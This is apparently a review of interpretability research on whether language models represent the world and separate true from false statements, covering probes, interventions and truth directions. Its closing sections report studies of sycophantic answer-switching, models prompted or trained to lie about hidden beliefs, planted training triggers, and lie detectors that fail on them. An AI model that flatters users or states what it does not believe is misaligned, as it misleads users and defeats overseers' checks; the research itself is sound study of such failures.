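| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
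| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. More flexible, nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Asking the model for a place's coordinates before giving its name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores.

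Gurnee and Tegmark raised the objection that their own map might come from the probe rather than the model. The model might have one direction for "in France", another for "in Peru" and so on, but nothing about where these countries are. A probe could then learn each country's average latitude from the training answers and place every French town in the middle of France.

To test whether the model itself had learned the geography, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probes' training data. For each place, they measured how often the predictions for other places landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did. Random predictions would give 50%. For the largest model, the figure rose from about 7% to 16% when the place's country was left out. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call these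 results weak evidence that the model had learned the geography.

### What word associations already contain

Gurnee and Tegmark contrasted real representations of the world with "superficial statistics", but they did not run their probes on vectors that contain only such statistics. Barenholtz (2026), who also argues that human language works without describing reality, did this in *World Properties without World Models* for the worldwide places and the historical figures. Barenholtz replaced each hidden state with the average of the static vectors for the words in the name, but kept the same kind of probe and the same division into training and test names.

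These averages gave an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the set of word vectors. The vectors for places further east were closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and the vectors for places further west were closer to those for American university names such as "purdue" and "ucla". A probe can combine many such associations into a fair guess at longitude, even though none of these words refers to one.

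Word averages are at a disadvantage because a word like "Washington" can mean a city, a state or a president, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles. Each article has one fixed vector, trained to predict the words around links to the article and the other articles it is linked with. The next table compares the vectors on the places and people that have an article vector.

| Vectors | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error for places | $R^2$, year of death | Median error for deaths |
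|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors closed most of the gap in $R^2$, but their typical error for places was still about three times Llama 2's.

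Barenholtz found that the language models' lead over word averages came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Guessing the average position of the places in each country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96, and knowing only the century of each death gives an $R^2$ that rounds to 1. Within a country, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama 2 and 0.06 for word averages. Within a century, probes on any of the vectors ordered people not much better than chance. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time, the probes did worse than guessing the average for all the vectors.

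In a further analysis, Barenholtz removed everything from Llama 2's hidden states that a linear method could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what remained. This probe ordered places within countries much better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe probably missed this finer information because nearly all of its possible error lay between countries. When Barenholtz also removed what static word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama 2 seems to contain some detailed geography that static word vectors lack.

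Barenholtz does not deny that language models have an internal model of the world. The language models' lead could come from richer word associations or from something else, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. The article vectors also had an advantage, because someone had already matched each name to the right article, and both the vectors and the place data came from Wikipedia. Barenholtz tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters and did not examine interventions.

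The reanalysis weakens the case that these probes reveal a map, but it does little to support the argument of the engineer on The Motte. If a probe can estimate a city's location from the words people write near its name, then distributional information is partly information about the world.

### Interventions on places and dates

In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Gurnee and Tegmark also found a single neuron, one unit of the network, whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a famous title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and held the neuron at different values. They tried this with one song, one film and one book, and in each case changing the neuron alone could change which decade the model predicted.

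In *More than Correlation*, the study of city positions that Williams discusses, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) changed the hidden states of cities in two older models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. According to Williams, pushing a city's hidden state away from its true position made the model clearly worse at completing sentences such as "Tokyo is located in the country of". Pushing it towards the true position helped little, and Chen and colleagues thought this might be because the model was already close to its best performance. But the sentences asked only for a country, so the experiment doesn't show that the models used any more precise information about location.

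*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested how well language models follow a series of moves through space. Replacing hidden states in the middle layers with ones from a different path shifted the answers towards that path. Removing the features most important for spatial tasks lowered accuracy by 14.5% on these problems and by 29% on problems about orientation, while removing unrelated features had almost no effect.

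### A board game as a small world

The best-known intervention experiments use the board game Othello, a much simpler world than geography. A player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves. Each token was the name of a square, such as C5. The network was never given the rules or a picture of the board, and the list didn't state which discs had changed colour.

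Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games could not explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games.

They then trained probes to read from the hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with at least 25% when trained on a network of the same shape with random weights. A random network's hidden states still carry traces of the moves it receives, so this comparison helps show how much of the board a probe can work out by itself from those traces.

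For the intervention, Li and colleagues adjusted the hidden states from a middle layer onwards until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's top eight and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It also worked on boards that no legal game can produce, for which the network could hardly have memorised the right moves. Errors there fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

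*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained with the wrong labels. Othello-GPT tracks which discs belong to the current player and which to the opponent, more than which are black and which are white. When the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was 99.6% accurate. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing.

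Their discovery also made the intervention simple. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, they added a vector in the "mine" direction for that square at each layer, and the errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction, which removes a disc, reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. Changing a hidden state along one of these directions changes the predicted moves as if a disc had changed, so directions in hidden-state space can encode a state of affairs, at least on a board.

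The network's representation of the board doesn't fully explain its moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in a game, they could often read the right moves from an earlier layer than the complete board. The network may use shortcuts at that stage, when most empty squares are legal moves. But changing the represented board still changed the network's late-game predictions, with an average of only 0.11 errors.

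In Othello, the list of moves completely determines the board, and every list in the training data is a legal game, whereas the sentence "Trump won the 2024 election" does not determine who won. Othello-GPT therefore shows that predicting sequences can teach a network to infer a situation that no token describes and use it, but not that the network could tell a true description from a false one.

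### Situations in stories

Some studies of ordinary text come closer to the way a model might represent an election report. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studied how two older models, BART and T5, processed descriptions of changing situations. In one example, a chest contains only a key, and then the sentence "You pick up the key" appears. The chest is now empty, although this is never stated.

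They used two collections of text. TextWorld contains text adventures with rooms, doors and objects, and Alchemy contains instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers. They first trained the models further on each collection, then trained probes to classify statements such as "the chest is empty" as true, false or still unknown at that point in the text. They counted an object as correct only if the probe classified every statement about it correctly.

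In TextWorld, the probes got 95% to 97% of objects or pairs of objects right, compared with 75% for a network with random weights. In Alchemy, they got 75% to 76% of beakers right, compared with 65%. Models that had skipped general pre-training did clearly worse, so most of the ability came from ordinary text. But the probes got every fact about a situation right only about half the time in TextWorld and at most 14% of the time in Alchemy. Li, Nye and Andreas also report that changing the hidden states predictably changed the text the models went on to write.

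### Who has which property

"Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist" contains the same words as "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse", so their averaged word vectors are identical and no probe could tell them apart from the averages. The same is true of "Trump beat Biden" and "Biden beat Trump". *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a way to recover who has which job from the hidden states of a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2.

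Their method has two steps. First, simple probes read each token separately and pick out names, countries, occupations and foods. These probes can detect Greg, Laura, a nurse and a physicist, but not which person is the nurse. The second step relies on earlier evidence that a token's hidden state is roughly the sum of two parts, one for its content and one that marks what it belongs with. If Greg is the nurse, the second parts for "Greg" and "nurse" are similar.

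To find the directions that carry this second part, Feng and colleagues took texts about two people and shifted the hidden states until the markings of the two were the same. The model should then be guessing, with an average probability of 0.5 for the right answer. They looked for small changes, $x$ to a name and $y$ to an attribute, that together brought the right answer back. If $F(x,y)$ is the average probability of the right answer, the matrix of second derivatives

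$$H=\nabla_x\nabla_y F(x,y)$$

shows which pairs of directions do this most strongly. The top 50 directions were enough, out of the 5,120 dimensions of a hidden state.

They confirmed this with an intervention. Let $P$ be the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector along those 50 directions, and $I$ the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. They replaced the hidden state for "Greg" by

$$(I-P)\,Z_{\text{Greg}}+P\,Z_{\text{Laura}}$$

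and did the reverse for "Laura". Each name kept its own content but got the other's marking, and the model then answered questions about each person with the other's attribute. Random sets of directions did not work, whatever their number.

The probes were trained on simple template sentences, but they also worked on short stories with the same content and on Spanish translations of those stories. Feng and colleagues tested cases where the model answered wrongly because of misleading instructions in the prompt, a hidden trigger planted during training, or its gender bias. The statements the probes recovered still matched the text more faithfully than the model's answers did. In such cases, the model had represented what the text said but did not report it.

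These results count against Pinker's remark that nothing in a neural network corresponds to a proposition. Denning and colleagues found little trace of who did what to whom in hidden states at the end of a sentence, but Feng and colleagues looked in the hidden states at the names and attributes, which may be a better place. Their setting was very limited, however, because each text described two people, with attributes from fixed lists. With three people, the swaps still worked, but the measure of which tokens belong together did not clearly separate the second person from the third.

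These probes also recover only what the text says. If a prompt says Harris won in 2024, a probe of this kind should recover that Harris won. That is the right result for checking whether a model has followed a text, but it doesn't show whether the model accepts the text as true.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A model can predict well without having an accurate internal map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Each transformer received a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, and predicted the next turn. Almost every predicted turn was legal, and a transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

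Vafa and colleagues argue that counting legal moves is a weak test. In a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, played until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will pick a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

They therefore tested whether each network allowed the same continuations after two routes that led to the same corner and had the same destination. The network trained on shortest routes passed only 10% of the time, and one trained on random walks passed 50%. The street map they reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random mistakes added to real routes at the same rate distorted the map much less.

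The practical consequences appeared when the researchers forced detours. After they replaced 10% of the shortest-route network's turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99% to 6%. The random-walk network was much more robust, and about half of its routes were still valid when they replaced 75% of its turns.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the hidden states of the same random-walk network and concluded that it has a very accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the hidden states that the taxi was there with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the hidden states when the taxi was one turn from its destination, subtracting the vector for its current intersection and adding the vector for another intersection next to the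 same destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the network then chose the turn that would be correct from the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and it did so only 8% of the time when the vectors came from random intersections.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the strange routes to the network misrepresenting its location on the map. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the hidden-state space, so their vectors overlap. On long trips that are still far from their destination, which hardly ever occur in training, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the signal for another can exceed it. Strengthening the right signal raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours from 63% to 72%. These improvements support their diagnosis, although some failures remained.

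Their defence applies to only one of the networks. In the network trained on shortest routes, 13% of intersections reached the same 90% accuracy, and in one trained on slightly varied shortest routes, 17% did. So the network that found the shortest route 97% of the time had one of the worst maps. The shape of the network also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reran the taxi test with a narrower, 48-layer network and found that the extra depth improved performance substantially.

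Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues. When two different sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it should have accepted the same further statements after either set, but it did so in only 21% of cases. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the test shows that a system can solve every puzzle with a full set of clues and still treat two descriptions of the same situation differently.

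### Planets without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a second study by some of the same researchers, examined what a network draws on when it learns a new task. The researchers trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the next positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them.

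The network predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions, and the program found a different, meaningless law for each sample of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. The same program recovered Newton's law from a comparison system that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

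They found something similar in Othello. They took networks that had learned the game and trained them to output the whole board. The predicted boards often had mistakes but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. On small new tasks that depended only on the board, a transformer with Othello training was no more consistent in its answers for identical boards than one without it. This doesn't contradict the earlier interventions, because the network can use the board to choose legal moves without relying on it when it learns a new task.

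Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) traced much of the failure with planets to how Vafa and colleagues had presented the data. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the network's vectors for the bins never formed an accurate map of space, which left it little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

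They then gave a transformer the coordinates as plain numbers, adding some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. A network that could see 100 earlier positions did not learn forces very precisely, but a probe could read the shape of the planet's ellipse from its hidden states with an $R^2$ of about 0.998. When the network could see only the last two positions, a probe could read the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999, but the ellipse with an $R^2$ of only about 0.9. The first network had learned something like Kepler's description of orbits, and the second something like Newton's.

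The Kepler-like network also made the better predictions. So a network can represent a planet's orbit accurately without representing a law of gravity, just as a model could represent who won an election without representing how votes produce a winner. But Liu and colleagues used only probes, so the networks may compute these ellipses and forces without using them to predict where the planet goes next.

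## Whether models separate true statements from false ones

A model can represent a board, an orbit or a story without containing anything that marks a sentence as true. To test whether models contain such a marker, researchers train probes on statements labelled true or false and look for a "truth direction", a direction in hidden-state space that separates the two groups. They have found one in many models, but it is harder to establish whether it tracks truth or something that usually accompanies it.

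### Early probes and the word "not"

Collin Burns and colleagues developed a method that needed no labels. They paired statements with opposite truth values, such as a sentence and its negation, and searched for a direction along which the two members of each pair lie far apart. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell instead collected 6,084 statements on six topics, each labeled true or false. They trained a small neural network to classify a model's hidden states for five of the topics and tested it on the sixth.

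Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. The probes labelled 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts correctly, although they hadn't been trained on that topic. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the facts, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

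They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in ordinary sentences but not in negated ones. The engineer on The Motte could suggest that this feature is word association. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" often occur together, so a probe that detected only that would accept both sentences.

### Cities, numbers and Spanish words

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) designed their data to rule out explanations like this one. They wrote 1,496 statements of the form "The city of Baghdad is in China", choosing the countries in the false ones so that no country's name was a clue to whether a statement was true. They also wrote 354 statements about the meanings of Spanish words and two sets of 1,980 comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". For further sets, they negated the statements about cities and Spanish words, or joined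 two statements about cities with "and" or "or". They kept the facts simple so that Llama 2 models would very likely have learned them.

To find out which hidden states to probe, Marks and Tegmark gave a model some labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and copied hidden states from that run into the first, one at a time. Copying moved the answer towards "TRUE" at three places. The effect was unsurprising at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The third place was the last word of the statement and its full stop. They suspected that the hidden states there recorded whether the whole statement was true.

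Their probe is very simple. Let $\mu^+$ be the average hidden state for true statements and $\mu^-$ the average for false ones. The direction is

$$\theta=\mu^+-\mu^-,$$

and after subtracting the overall average from a new hidden state $x$, the probe calls the statement true if $\theta\cdot x$ is positive. The usual alternative, logistic regression, looks for the direction that best divides the training examples. If another feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression may tilt its direction to cancel that feature out. This helps it classify the examples, but the tilted direction may be a worse match for the one that the model uses.

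For the probes, Marks and Tegmark gave the models each statement on its own, without asking whether it was true. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, both "larger" and "smaller", labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Learning which number words go together seems unlikely to help a probe judge whether "nariz" means "giraffe".

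A truth probe might still detect only how probable a piece of text is. To check, Marks and Tegmark took 10,000 passages that made no factual claim and ended each with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. A probe trained to tell these apart did well on the plain Spanish statements, where truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95. It did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation was negative, such as the negated Spanish statements (−0.89). Negation can make the probable completion false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, Llama 2 makes "France" the most probable country. A probe that is right about both plain and negated sentences therefore can't be measuring only how probable they are.

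### Making a model call a false statement true

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models used these directions. They gave a model two labelled Spanish translations, then a third statement and "This statement is:". They added $\theta$ to the hidden states at the end of the third statement if it was false, and subtracted $\theta$ if it was true. They scaled $\theta$ so that adding it to the average hidden state for false statements would give the same probe score as the average for true ones.

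Let $D$ be the model's probability for "TRUE" minus its probability for "FALSE", averaged over many statements. For false statements, the size of the effect is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, changed}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}}.$$

The measure for false statements is 0 if the intervention has no effect and 1 if the intervention makes the model label them true as confidently as it labels true statements. The measure for true statements is the same with true and false swapped.

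| Source of the direction | Method | 13 billion parameters: false to true / true to false | 70 billion parameters: false to true / true to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference of means | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
| Numbers, "larger" and "smaller" | Difference of means | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
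| Probable and improbable text | Difference of means | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

The most striking result is in the first row, where a direction taken from statements about cities reversed most of the strength of the model's verdicts on Spanish words. One of the engineer's critics had predicted that adding a suitable "falsehood" vector would reverse a model's prediction, and that is roughly what happened in this narrow setting.

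The last row is awkward for Marks and Tegmark because that direction came from text with no factual claims. They suggest that it worked because truth and probability nearly coincide for plain Spanish statements, but they leave the result partly unexplained. The interventions show that the models' verdicts depend on these directions, but not that the directions represent only truth.

### One direction for truth and one that flips

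The direction that separated true statements from false ones sometimes differed between datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for "larger" statements was nearly opposite to the one for "smaller" statements, while in the 70-billion-parameter model the two kinds shared a direction. In the first version of *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations. A model might have no truth direction, only other features that sometimes accompany truth. It might have a separate truth direction for each type of statement. Or it might have a general truth direction alongside features that accompany truth in one dataset and falsehood in another. They thought the third explanation fitted their results best.

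Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, expressed a version of the third explanation as a formula. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the hidden state at the end of a statement as

$$h\approx\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average for statements of that topic and type. The vector $t_G$ always points from false to true. The vector $t_P$ points from false to true in plain sentences, but from true to false in negated ones.

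This accounts for the trouble with "not". In plain sentences, the gap between the true and false averages is $2(t_G+t_P)$, so a difference-of-means probe trained on them learns the sum of the two vectors. In negated sentences, the gap is $2(t_G-t_P)$. The amount by which the probe scores true negated sentences above false ones is therefore proportional to

$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2.$$

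If the two vectors have the same length, the probe does no better than chance on negated sentences. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe labels true negated sentences false and false ones true, which would explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's accuracies fell below 50%.

If the training data includes both kinds of sentence, one can estimate the two vectors separately. In Llama 3 8B, $t_G$ ranked true statements above false ones with an AUC of 0.98. A classifier built on $t_G$ correctly classified 94% of statements on topics left out of its training. It also worked on sentences with "and" or "or", and was only a few percentage points less accurate on German translations than on English. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in models from Google and Mistral.

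Two directions like these accounted for more than 60% of the variation related to truth, but only about 10% of all the variation in the hidden states. A comparison of whole vectors, such as cosine similarity, would mostly reflect the other 90%.

Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at all 32 layers of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, meaning that they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The probes in the middle layers ranked negated statements correctly.

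The two directions changed along with this. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and after that $t_G$ became dominant while $t_P$'s share shrank. If we treat these shares as squared lengths, the formula above predicts the reversal in the early layers and the recovery later. Poulis and colleagues conclude that Bürger's group had measured the model partway through its computation.

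Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar change in Llama 2. They suggest that the early layers represent something like how closely a city and a country are associated. A close association suggests that a plain sentence is true but that a negated one is false. If they are right, the sceptic is correct about the early layers, where the "truth" probe mostly detects which words belong together, but later layers combine that information with the word "not" and track truth in both kinds of sentence.

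### When the answer has to be worked out

Llama 3.1 8B can answer a question about Paris by recalling one fact. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require several facts, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUC of 0.82, and one trained on a two-city version reached 0.57 on the five-city version. Probes began to do worse when the lists had three cities. The model can solve the two-city version by checking each city, without having to count.

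Arithmetic showed the same pattern. True and false sums with one operation, like "37 + 15 = 52", separated well, though only in later layers. The two groups increasingly overlapped with two or three operations. A probe trained on sums with two operations had an AUC below 0.65 on sums with three.

By analogy, the signal might be clear for "Trump won the 2016 election" and much weaker for "Republicans won exactly two of the four presidential elections from 2012 to 2024", although both are true. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could judge the harder statements itself. It may not have worked out the answer by the full stop, where they took the hidden state. A model that writes out its reasoning can count in the text first, but this test did not allow that.

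### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how far a truth direction extends beyond facts of this sort. They collected statements that were true by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), by observation, by logic, in fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") or, in a looser sense, by ethics. For example, they counted "I told the jury the correct information" as ethically true because it describes good conduct. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

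These probes did barely better than chance on two kinds of lying, with AUCs of about 0.55. The first was sycophancy. Ying and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about science or mathematics, then asked it again with a note in which the user claimed relevant expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and preferred a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer.

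For the second, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then added true and false statements. Here they counted a true statement as the lie, because the user expected a false one. A probe that still tracked truth would have an AUC near 0, and one that tracked whether the model met the user's expectation would have an AUC near 1. The AUC of about 0.55 means the probes did neither reliably.

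When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of truth together, it did well on every one. They infer that models contain some directions that apply to almost every kind of truth, some that apply to a few and some that apply to only one. A probe trained on narrow data picks up a mixture of these, so it can fail on other kinds even if a general direction exists. This seems right, but the success of the probe trained on all the kinds doesn't show that the model uses one general signal, because the probe could combine several narrow signals into a single score.

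An intervention by Ying and colleagues gives some reason for that doubt. They took 1,024 factual questions, paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, and pushed the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B along different truth directions. Narrow directions raised the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are much smaller than the ones Marks and Tegmark found, but Marks and Tegmark changed whether a model judged a given statement true, while Ying and colleagues tried to change which answer it would give. A model might use a truth direction mainly for judging statements.

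The study also has a bearing on the argument about vector direction. One might expect a probe to work on a new kind of truth if its direction has a high cosine similarity with that of a probe trained on that kind. Across pairs of datasets, however, ordinary cosine similarity predicted the AUCs with an $R^2$ of only 0.56. Ying and colleagues did much better with

$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b)=\frac{a^{\top}\Sigma\,b}{\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma\,a}\,\sqrt{b^{\top}\Sigma\,b}},$$

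where $a$ and $b$ are the two probes' weights and $\Sigma$ records how the hidden states in the test data vary. This raised the $R^2$ to 0.98. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it ignores directions in which the hidden states hardly vary. Ordinary cosine similarity counts those directions as much as any others.

Training after the first stage also made sycophancy harder to detect with probes. Probes trained on the kinds of truth other than ethics detected it with an AUC of 0.74 before Meta turned the 70-billion-parameter model into an assistant, and 0.62 afterwards. Ying and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than the models developers build them from.

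### Odd wording and added context

A person who knows that Paris is in France can usually recognise the fact despite a typing error. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether models still separate true statements from false ones after changes like this. They added typing errors and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a low score could not be due only to an old probe failing to transfer.

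For simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC started at 0.96 or higher. It generally fell as the sentences became less like training text. Haller and colleagues estimated this likeness from the probability the model assigned to each sentence. The AUC fell for all ten models they tested, though at very different rates, and most steeply for the largest, Llama 3.1 70B. The decline was much the same for questions that a model answered correctly in their normal form as for the full set. The separation was also fragile for some well-documented subjects, including high-school US history.

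Negation no longer reduced the nonlinear probe's accuracy once it was retrained on negated sentences. This result supports Bürger's group over the stronger conclusion that some readers drew from Levinstein and Herrmann. The hidden states contained information about negated sentences, but the earlier probes had not learned to extract it.

The two groups' results on translation are harder to reconcile. In Bürger and colleagues' study, accuracy fell by only a few points in German, whereas in Haller's, translation reduced the AUC more than its effect on the sentences' probability would suggest. This may be because a native speaker checked the German sentences, while Haller and colleagues relied on machine translation, which could have changed some of the facts. Typing errors can also change a fact if they fall in the name of a city. Part of the decline may therefore come from changes to the statements'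 content, not only from their unfamiliar form.

Asking a model to judge a statement also seems to change the direction that separates true from false in its hidden states. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple statements about cities were almost at right angles to those found without the question. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. A probe made for one setting may therefore fail in the other.

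Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied longer contexts, including background text for 907 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They told a model either to support a claim or to refute it, and took the hidden state just before the model began to write. For each claim, the "truth vector" was the hidden state for the true response minus the one for the false response. The angle between the vectors with and without the context was close to 90 degrees in early layers and smallest in the middle ones. Contexts that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector further than contexts that agreed with it.

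The angles Adarsh and colleagues measured show how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a claim, whichever of the two is correct. Swapping every "true" and "false" label would have reversed both vectors for each claim and left the angle between them unchanged. The angles are still relevant to a chatbot that reads news reports before it answers, but they can't show whether a report makes the model's representation of the truth more or less accurate.

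### What a truth probe detects

Many of the sentences in these experiments, such as "'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", probably appear in no corpus. A probe that classifies such sentences correctly can't be detecting whether a sentence occurred in the training text, or even whether similar sentences are common. Marks and Tegmark make a similar point, but they grant that they can't distinguish being true from being widely believed, because all their statements are uncontroversial.

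A probe trained on facts about the world also works on statements about *The Lord of the Rings*, such as the one about Frodo, even though Frodo never existed. This suggests that the probe detects something like the accepted answer for the subject at hand. The transfer to ethics suggests an even broader property, since a sentence about telling a jury the truth counted as "true" only because people approve of what it describes. The probe might partly respond to whether a sentence is acceptable.

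Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate several of these possibilities in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They gave three models the roles of people who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist or an astronomer who puts the earth at the centre. They collected 8,916 answers, half from these roles and half from the ordinary assistant. A probe could separate the two groups just by detecting the instruction to play a role, so they also placed answers from both groups after the same instruction. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested then failed to separate the true answers from the false ones.

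To find out why, they built three further tests in which truth conflicts with another property:

- For likelihood, the prompt says that wrong answers earn points and gives examples, so the model finds a wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- For the belief of a role, the prompt says that a character privately believes a false sum but may or may not say so.
- For obedience, the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the model's reply gives either 13 in round brackets or 11 in square ones.

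The eight probes each failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts plus examples in which the answer conflicted with an instruction, passed all three. This suggests that these models contain a signal closer to truth, but that most training data also lets a probe succeed by detecting something else.

Even the new probe doesn't resolve the main ambiguity. Von Klinski and colleagues wanted to know whether a probe could recover what the model would normally say, so they dropped every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong. The true answer and the model's normal answer are therefore the same throughout their data, and a probe for either would get the same score.

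*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Cooney trained 13 models to state the opposite of a hidden belief and confirmed the beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Two kinds of probe and a method based on token probabilities worked on models prompted to lie, but did much worse on these 13. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, partly because Cooney had picked beliefs that showed up there.

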